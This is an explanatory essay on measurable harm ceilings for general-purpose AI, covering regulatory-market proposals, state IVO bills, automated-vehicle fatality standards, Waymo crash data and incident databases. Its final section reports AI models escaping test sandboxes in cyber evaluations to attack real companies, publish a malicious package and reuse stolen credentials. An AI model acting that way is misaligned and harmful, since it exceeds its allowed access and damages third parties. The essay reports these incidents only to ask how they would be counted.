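# Measurable harm limits that a government could set for general-purpose AI

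## What a harm target is and how to judge one

A harm target is a numerical limit that a public authority sets on some harm, with a unit, a period and a way of measuring it. Emissions limits for factories are a familiar example, and a cap on injury crashes per million miles would be one for self-driving cars. Targets for general-purpose AI models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are much less settled. People disagree about what the number should count, let alone how high it should be. In 2026, several US states worked on legislation for the inspectors who might one day enforce such a number, but their lawmakers left the number itself to be chosen later or by someone else.

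### Fixing the result and leaving the method

A harm target is the numerical form of performance-based regulation, in which regulators set a result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Regulators can also prescribe a design, such as a type of valve or a thickness of steel, or require a process, in which a firm lists its own risks and writes a plan for handling them. Scholars call this last approach management-based regulation.

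*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites a Canadian toy rule that shows how concrete a technical requirement can be. A soft toy fails if a sample of its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. The manufacturer may use any fabric and any treatment that passes. The test is a proxy measure because it measures how fabric burns, which is easier to observe than injuries to children and which regulators expect to move with them. An outcome measure would count the burns children suffer.

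AI law mostly regulates how companies manage risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to assess systemic risks to public health, safety and security, but Hadfield and Clark point out that it does not define an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure one. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, each company writes its own objectives. A 2026 Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, the firms building the most capable models. However, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law as centered on risk frameworks that the developers write themselves. China is a partial exception because it uses numerical pass rates on sets of test questions.

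### Where the comparison with car crashes comes from

Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic first circulated their proposal in 2019. The proposal responds to two complaints about existing regulation.

Hadfield and Clark describe a technical deficit and a democratic deficit in how governments regulate AI. The technical deficit is that governments can require an AI system to be "fair" or "robust", but they struggle to turn those words into something an engineer can build to, and the technology changes faster than they can respond. The democratic deficit arises when governments hand the details to industry standards bodies, because private actors then make choices about values that nobody elected them to make. Hadfield and Clark accept engineers setting standards for steam boilers, since everyone agrees that boilers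 should not explode, but they object to private actors deciding how much discrimination or instability to accept in exchange for a useful product.

Hadfield and Clark propose a market in regulation. A government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require AI firms to buy the services of one. The private regulator would work out the technical requirements. The government would audit the results and could revoke the license of a regulator whose clients miss the outcomes. For self-driving cars, Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments set "metric thresholds for accident rates or traffic congestion" and then work out how much each private regulator contributes to any excess. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much harm they allow, because the government would set that limit for all of them.

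The two use an accident rate for cars but don't yet propose an equivalent number for general-purpose models. Their worked example is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. They propose starting with the principle that a licensed testing company's work must give "high confidence" that the model will withstand state-of-the-art attempts to extract such help. A panel of experts would decide what high confidence means, and metrics might follow later. This seems a sensible way to begin.

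Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the scheme could fail in several ways. If only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, there may be too few customers to sustain competing regulators. Private regulators might help their clients cheat, and governments might neglect to supervise them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX as examples of failed oversight. A published harm rate gives some protection against cheating and poor supervision because outsiders can check it, but only if they can get the data.

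### The parts of a target

Under a hypothetical rule for robotaxis, no operator may exceed one injury crash per million miles in a calendar year. The transport ministry counts the crashes from mandatory reports, and an operator over the limit loses its permit. Writing this rule requires six decisions: which event counts as harm, how to measure exposure (the amount of use, here miles), how high the limit is, what period it covers, who measures, and what follows a breach. The harm rate is the number of events divided by exposure.

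Exposure, the amount of use that harms are counted against, is probably the part of a target most worth arguing about. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who hold ten million conversations in a year, and 100 of those conversations, each with a different user, lead to some agreed harm. The rate is one in 100,000 conversations, or one in 10,000 users. Both figures are correct. If the provider then starts a new conversation whenever a user pauses for an hour, the same use might yield twenty million conversations, which would halve the rate per conversation without making anyone safer.

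The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) comes closest to a legal template for harm targets. The bill would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would check AI systems against standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. An applicant would file a plan with the state's commissioner of commerce. For each risk it covers, the plan must define an acceptable level, name measurable metrics, give target levels with the data sources behind them, and describe how the IVO will keep checking that the systems it has verified still meet those targets.

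| Part of a target | Invented robotaxi rule | Under SF 4636 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Injury crash | The IVO names the risks, within personal injury and property damage |
| Exposure | Miles driven | No set unit; the IVO chooses its metrics |
| Ceiling | One per million miles | The IVO proposes it; the commissioner judges whether it is adequate |
| Period | Calendar year | "Ongoing" checks and an annual report |
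| Who measures | Transport ministry | The IVO |
| What follows a breach | Loss of permit | Corrective action, then loss of verification |

Verification is voluntary under the bill, so losing it has to have a consequence. A developer that lost it would lose a protection in court, a rebuttable presumption that it is not liable for injuries arising from the verified risk. While the system is verified, an injured person would need evidence to overcome that presumption.

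The third row shows the important difference from Hadfield and Clark's design. They want government to choose the outcome, whereas Minnesota's commissioner would only approve or reject a figure that the verifier had chosen. Verifiers would presumably look for customers among developers, who have reasons to prefer a loose figure, so preventing loose figures would depend heavily on the commissioner's review. An IVO could also revise its plan with immediate effect, and the commissioner would then have six months to object.

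Another clause is hard to reconcile with an acceptable level of risk. The commissioner must revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified "causes material harm" of the type it was supposed to prevent, although the commissioner may first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. Any acceptable level above zero implies that some harm will happen. Read literally, the clause allows no material harm of that type, so an IVO that verified a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might soon lose its license.

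The bill appears to have stalled. The Senate referred it to committee on March 23, 2026, and track.mn lists no later action (*SF4636*, 2026). A House committee heard the companion bill, HF 4544, on April 7 (Minnesota House, 2026). According to the Minnesota House minutes, the committee laid that bill over, meaning it set the bill aside.

California has a less demanding law, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 9, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must list the metrics and methods they propose to use, but they don't have to propose an acceptable level of risk or a target. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An audit done to a recognized standard would count as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but would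 not create a legal presumption.

Legislators had considered something closer to a target. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a June draft that would have had a state commission write standards for AI audits. They would have included criteria for whether a system keeps its risk at a level "appropriate" to its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the severity of possible harm. The final law has neither the commission nor the criteria. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the California laws a small step in the right direction, but told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best against defined expectations.

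The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, and to consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk are available. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026, but does not appear to have come out yet.

All three efforts fall short of the theory behind them. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, describes a partnership in which government defines the outcomes and IVOs compete to verify them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored the California bill and testified at the Minnesota hearing. The paper compares this arrangement to US stockbroking, where a private body, FINRA, regulates thousands of firms under the supervision of a federal agency. California enacted something closer to supervision of the IVOs and has not yet defined the outcomes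 they would verify.

### Harm, risk and capability

The word "target" can cover numbers of quite different kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another. An outcome measure is a count or rate of harm that has already happened, such as injury crashes per million miles. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm: for instance, that a model may add no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack killing over 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. An example would be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. (The numbers in these examples are inventions.)

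Each kind of target has a weakness. Outcome measures show a harm only after it has happened, which is too late for a harm that must not happen even once. Nobody can measure a one-in-100,000 chance of a mass killing by counting past cases, so a risk threshold rests on somebody's estimate. Testers can check a capability before release, but a model that can break into networks may do no damage if only a few trusted defenders have access to it.

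Governments have also used thresholds that are even less directly related to harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold was easy to define, but it set no limit on harm. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Four tests for a proposed number

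Whether a number can work as a ceiling depends first on whether anyone can measure it. The data must exist, someone other than the regulated firm must be able to get them, and there must be enough events to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Rare harms make the last condition hard to meet. If a fleet drives a million miles without an injury crash, its true rate could still be as high as about three per million miles, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so the fleet could not show that it met the invented ceiling of one per million. Test scores produce plenty of data, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend.

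A regulator also has to ask whether a firm can game the number, improving it without reducing the harm it is meant to measure. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his work on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The provider that splits long conversations into short ones games its harm rate by inflating the denominator. A developer could also train a model on the questions in a safety test, or make it harder for users to report harm.

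Measures tend to become less reliable once they are used as targets (Goodhart's law), but some stay more reliable than others. For example, it is hard to get a toy's fabric through the flame test without making the fabric less flammable. A reasonable rule of thumb is that a measure stays reliable as a target when the easiest way to improve it also reduces the harm.

Judging a harm target also requires attribution, which means working out how much of the harm this particular system caused, as opposed to its user, another product, or events that would have happened anyway. When a car hits a pedestrian, the car's involvement is clear, but when someone harms themselves after months of talking to a chatbot, investigators may also find an illness, a bereavement and a second chatbot that could have contributed. Courts would face the same problem under Minnesota's liability presumption, because it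 applies only where the injury arose from the specific risk that the IVO had verified.

Lastly, a regulator should be able to compare the figure across deployments. Crash statistics already have this problem, because a mile driven past a school is not the same exposure as a mile on an empty highway. AI deployments vary far more than driving conditions do. One harmful conversation in 100,000 might be a poor record for a tool that helps accountants and a good one for a service that people turn to in a crisis. The way a model is released also matters, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, while the publisher of open weights, which anyone can download and run, mostly cannot.

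### Why a general-purpose model is harder than a car

A car has one main use, but a language model can give legal advice, write malware and comfort a teenager, and no single harmful event covers all three. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes the uses of large AI models as apparently limitless and argues that governments may need to regulate the base technology as well as the products built on it, as they do with electricity. The comparison is limited because engineers know what a given voltage will do to a person, whereas the harm a language model can do varies with its use.

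Harm is harder to count when there are intermediaries between the developer and the people affected. A developer may sell access to its model to a software firm, which builds a product that hospital staff use on patients. The developer may never hear about a patient who is harmed, and the hospital that treated the patient did not design or test the model. A limit on harm has to apply to one of these parties, and whichever it is will lack some of the information needed to comply.

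Crash rates mostly reflect accidents, but people deliberately cause some of the AI harms that worry governments most. The rate of these harms depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and which model they prefer. A developer's harm rate could therefore fall because its safeguards improved or because criminals moved to a competitor.

Operating conditions also keep changing. Hadfield and Clark note that designers put AI tools on the market that they cannot test in every use. Customers can then alter the model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. Hadfield cites a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, and it then advised hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. A regulator may learn little about the altered system from a rate measured before such a change. The Minnesota bill's drafters seem to have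 anticipated this, since an IVO's plan must include rules for disclosing risks that arise from fine-tuning after verification.

Regulators can buy a car, take it apart and crash-test it, but Hadfield observes that they cannot do the equivalent with the most advanced AI models, because companies keep the methods and training data secret and outside researchers cannot reproduce the largest systems. Companies also hold much of the exposure data in their logs, including the number of conversations, their length and what people asked for. To calculate a harm rate for a chatbot, a government would first need the legal power to demand the data for the denominator.

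## Crash and fatality rates for automated vehicles

A numerical limit on harm comes closer to working for self-driving cars than for any other AI system, yet regulators have been wary of committing to a number. The EU gives a fatality rate, but only in a footnote, and manufacturers may use something else. The UK and the United Nations have chosen a standard expressed in words.

### The EU's fatality rate

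The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that their driving systems are free of "unreasonable risk". This means that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not be higher than with a manually driven vehicle providing a comparable service in comparable situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, but they must take into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven manual vehicles and the state of the technology.

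In a footnote to that requirement, the Commission gives an "indicative" criterion for bringing a system to market of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It based this rate on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that doing so results in no unreasonable risk. The footnote sets no period for counting deaths and no consequence for exceeding the rate, so it falls well short of a full harm target.

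Measuring exposure in hours also makes a limit looser per mile for slower vehicles. A ceiling of one death in ten million hours equals one death in 600 million miles at an average of 60 miles per hour, but one in 150 million miles at 15 miles per hour, so it is four times looser per mile for a slow shuttle than for a fast truck. A regulator would also have to decide whether time spent waiting at the curb with the system switched on counts as operation. If it does, an operator could lower its death rate by letting cars wait.

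The regulation has firmer requirements for particular situations. For example, a vehicle traveling at up to 60 km/h in a town must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. These requirements are proxy measures, like the flame test for toys, and an approval authority can check them on a track in an afternoon.

The Commission amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for cars that park themselves, including a top speed of 30 km/h. It is also a step towards letting manufacturers sell such cars in unlimited numbers. Until then, EU law had allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

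### How much driving it takes to show that a rate is low

A fleet that has never killed anyone has an observed fatality rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher, and it is simple to calculate how much higher.

Suppose that deaths occur independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. Over *n* hours the fleet should expect *rn* deaths, and under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of *r* at which a clean record of this length would occur only 5 percent of the time:

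e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The number of hours a fleet must run without a death to show that it meets a given ceiling is three divided by the ceiling. For the EU's ceiling of 10^-7 deaths per hour, that is 30 million hours, which would take a fleet of 1,500 vehicles running day and night more than two years. If one person died during that time, the three in the formula would become about 4.7, and the fleet would need 47 million hours in total.

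Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, applied the same reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

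These distances are minimums, since they assume that nobody dies. Over 275 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths and have a 5 percent chance of none. The chance of no deaths is 22 percent for a fleet twice as safe and 74 percent for one ten times as safe. A regulator that required 275 million miles without a death would therefore reject most fleets that were twice as safe as human drivers. It could instead allow a few deaths over a longer distance, but this would expose the public to more driving by a fleet whose safety was still in doubt.

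The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but companies keep changing the software. Strictly speaking, the count of miles should restart after any update that alters how the car drives. The EU requires vehicles to record which software version was running at each collision, so a regulator could separate the crashes by version, but each version would have driven only a fraction of the total miles.

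No manufacturer can collect 30 million hours of driving before it is allowed to sell a car. It has to rely on track tests, audits and simulation, and on estimating the rate of a rare failure from the rates of more common ones. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and radar both miss the person, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100 million encounters, and testers can check each sensor separately with tens of thousands of trials. But if heavy rain affects both sensors, the failures could coincide far more often. A claim to meet 10^-7 before launch therefore depends heavily on assumptions such as the independence of failures.

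### The careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write safety principles, rather than setting a fatality rate. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles. This part of the act is not yet in force.

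In June 2026, the UK Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), which proposed that automated vehicles should match careful and competent drivers. It argued that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted the public on three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

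Under the draft, officials would judge vehicles by their behavior: control of the vehicle, anticipation of hazards, obedience to traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adaptation to conditions. These criteria are closer to a driving test than to a crash statistic. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, using as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. The Department for Transport expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible, but behavior is only a proxy for safety, and only crash data can confirm the prediction. The act requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year, which provides a later check.

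Industry respondents told the department that a standard above "careful and competent" would not be measurable, but the "careful and competent" standard they prefer is almost as hard to measure. Calculating a crash rate for careful drivers requires knowing how many miles they drive, and ordinary road statistics don't separate those miles from everyone else's. For example, police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. The available human baseline is therefore the average driver, which is a lower standard than the one in the act.

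In June 2026 a UN forum approved global rules requiring automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A January draft of the rules contained no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would instead present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. A related regulation, for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals, is still a draft. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, according to a United Nations notice dated July 30 (2026).

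The UN Economic Commission for Europe's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose whether to apply the standard by comparing the system with a reference driver, assessing its behavior, or doing both. It would not rank these approaches. This flexibility makes sense while methods are immature, but two companies could then meet the same standard with evidence that isn't comparable.

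### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) had earlier reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months. The June total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

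Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't test the fatality benchmark directly. For more common harms, the differences are large:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
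| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo would meet the hypothetical limit of one injury crash per million miles in all five areas, while human drivers, as estimated by the company's benchmark, would exceed it in all five.

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas Waymo serves. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where its cars operate, which excluded freeways. They then added injury crashes that people never reported to the police. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because driving downtown all day carries different risks from commuting in the suburbs.

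The published figures imply that Waymo vehicles had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo calculates 95 percent confidence intervals for crash rates using an exact Poisson method, which here gives a range of roughly 0.002 to 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. The top of this range is less than a sixth of the human benchmark, so chance is not a good explanation for the gap. The range does not account for errors in the benchmark.

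The results for single cities need more caution. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, which the company presents as a 100 percent reduction in each city. In Los Angeles the fleet drove 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of about 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the absence of serious-injury crashes does not yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

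Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. At intersections, its vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected from human drivers. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected, and nine with cyclists, against 65 expected. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 against 169 expected. Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, but these crashes were too rare to establish a difference from human drivers.

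Waymo wrote this analysis of its own product, and its staff developed much of the method. But the analysis uses crash reports that Waymo must file with the government, and the company publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. An executive at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has praised Waymo for releasing the data. The transport journalist Andrew Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered an earlier release incomplete. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's earlier results to support its own proposal but cautions that they may not apply to other operators or to British roads.

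### What counts as a crash, and whose crash it is

In the United States, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. According to Waymo, the order covers physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. The agency can investigate an operator whose reports look inconsistent. Chatbot companies have no comparable legal duty to report each harmful event to regulators.

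The reporting threshold for automated vehicles is much lower than for human drivers, who often settle minor collisions without calling the police. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police statistics would therefore mean comparing many minor collisions with mostly larger crashes, so the company concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

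Injury crashes are also underreported. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent never reach police records, so Waymo scales up the human benchmark to compensate. Without that adjustment, the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would be about 2.6, and Waymo's 82 percent advantage would shrink to about 74 percent. The company makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its advantage there may be larger than it appears. A single adjustment is unlikely to reverse a gap of this size, but it could determine whether a fleet only slightly better than human drivers passed.

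The mix of roads affects crash rates even more. On Waymo's adjusted benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a national ceiling were set at two injury crashes per million miles, the average driver in Phoenix would meet it, while the average driver in San Francisco would exceed it more than threefold. A company could also meet the ceiling by withdrawing from difficult streets, without making its cars drive better. A ceiling set as a share of the local human rate would be fairer and harder to game, but it would give a lot of influence to whoever calculates that rate.

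Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in some of those, a person may have driven into the back of a robotaxi. Counting every crash means the regulator doesn't have to decide who was to blame for each one, and it discourages operators from programming cars to brake so abruptly that others hit them. However, it also holds operators responsible for other people's mistakes.

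Waymo's crash count leaves out some crashes for which a robotaxi may bear responsibility. If a car swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits a lamppost, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it excludes the crash from its comparison with human drivers because police records on those drivers don't count vehicles that made no contact. For a similar reason, it excludes crashes in which its car was legally parked.

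Insurance claims offer a partial check on crash rates, since liability insurers generally pay for harm that their customers caused. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers overall. Crash rates and insurance claims treat fault differently, and both are lower for Waymo, though both comparisons rely on the company's data.

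### What a general-purpose model lacks

Crash rates per mile can be compared across operators, and researchers can adjust them for the difficulty of the streets. General-purpose models have no such common unit of use. Counting conversations would miss much of their use, because a model working as an agent may run for hours without one.

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers makes a limit politically easier to set. Societies already tolerate a known number of road deaths, so a government can require robotaxis to be safer than human drivers without first deciding how many deaths are acceptable. For a chatbot, the right human comparison is unclear. Someone asking about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or asked a friend, and bad advice from friends is not recorded the way crashes are.

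Crashes are also easier to detect than harm from a chatbot's advice. They set off airbags, leave damage and bring out the police, and the injured person usually knows what happened. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may never connect the resulting harm to that advice, and the provider may see only a conversation that ended normally.

Finally, crashes are easier to trace to a particular system than harms such as AI-written fraud. Investigators know which vehicle was in the crash, who operated it and often which software it was running, but they can seldom tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it.

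A chatbot service that handled a billion conversations in a week without a single instance of some harm could put the true rate below about three per billion conversations. A robotaxi fleet needs years to gather enough data to satisfy the same rule. However, the chatbot service would have difficulty confirming that no harm had occurred. This is easier when a model has one narrow job. If a clinic uses a model to answer its phones, it can count the calls, follow up with the patients and compare the results with those of the receptionists who did the work before.

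## A ceiling on the number of reported AI incidents

The simplest harm target for general-purpose AI would be a cap on incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A government could, for example, allow each developer ten a year and fine any that exceeded the limit. The rule would need only a list of incidents, not data on conversations or users, and such lists already exist. But developers discover many of their own incidents, so a cap would tend to punish the ones that search hardest.

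### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public collection of cases drawn mostly from news reports. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for it to qualify. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software that searches the news in many languages.

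The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. A cap of ten could therefore be lenient or severe, depending on which source the government used.

Both totals have risen sharply, but they rise with press interest as well as with harm. The OECD notes on its monitor that incidents seem to be getting more media attention, yet have fallen as a share of all AI news. Stanford HAI reports a survey in which the share of businesses that had experienced an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's yearly total grew by 55 percent. But among the businesses that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent, so the survey doesn't show that harm was flat.

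The count also depends on what interests the editors. The AI Incident Database added 148 cases between May and July 2026, and judging by their titles, 15 of them came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, writes in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that he noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

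Widely used products also attract more reports. Eleven of the new cases concerned chatbots and violence, self-harm or dangerous advice, and nine of those involved ChatGPT or its GPT-4o model. ChatGPT has more users than any other chatbot, so it would probably lead the list even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. The same batch included 27 cases of scams and impersonation, such as cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls, but none of their titles mentions a general-purpose model. If each developer had its own cap, most of these cases would not count toward any of them.

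The figures for past years also keep changing because editors continue to add cases to them, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). A developer found to be within the cap in January could therefore be found over it by June for the same year.

### What developers have to report

A government could count reports from developers instead of press reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main elements of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do so.

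| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury or death from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | "Critical safety incidents", much as in California | Deaths; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
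| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Must the report include usage figures? | No | No | No |

These duties would not supply the data for a cap. California defines incidents so narrowly that most developers will probably have nothing to report in most years. Catastrophic harm, for instance, starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers also don't have to report how much people use their models, so regulators couldn't calculate an incident rate. California keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders couldn't check a developer's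 count.

Another weakness of the deadlines is that they start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer can avoid them by not looking for incidents. Illinois may be better able to address this because its law requires independent auditors, who could check whether a developer searches its records. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

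### Counting the Claude intrusions

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was the first, reporting on July 21 that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

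In each of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The environment came from Irregular, an Israeli company that builds such tests.

In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about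 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it recognized that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The number of incidents in all this depends on what the rule counts:

| What the rule counts | Claude's total |
|---|---|
| Underlying errors | 1, if the same misconfiguration caused every case |
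| Incidents, as Anthropic divides them | 4 |
| Test runs that attacked real systems | 7 |
| Machines that ran the malicious package | 15 |

Anthropic would meet a cap of ten under the first three definitions and exceed it under the last.

The editors of the AI Incident Database gave each of Anthropic's four cases its own number (*Incident 1628*, 2026, and later entries). They have a rule for grouping "variants", which are cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one. The rule would merge the four Opus 4.7 runs. Whether it should merge all of Anthropic's cases depends on whether "Claude" is one AI system or several.

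In May 2026, during another Irregular test, one of Google's Gemini models entered the protected systems of three real companies by guessing a password in one case and using credentials from public repositories in the other two. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity AI systems* lists this as one incident, while Anthropic's first disclosure, which also involved three organizations, produced three. There are reasons for the difference, since Anthropic's cases involved three models and three scenarios. But under a cap, an editor's decision about how to group cases could cost a company a great deal of money.

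The OECD's monitor grouped the cases in yet another way. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combined intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models in one entry. Three weeks later, after more press coverage, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) described Anthropic's cases again in a new entry. Software writes the explanations for these classifications, and it classified the intrusions in the first entry as harm to "human or fundamental rights".

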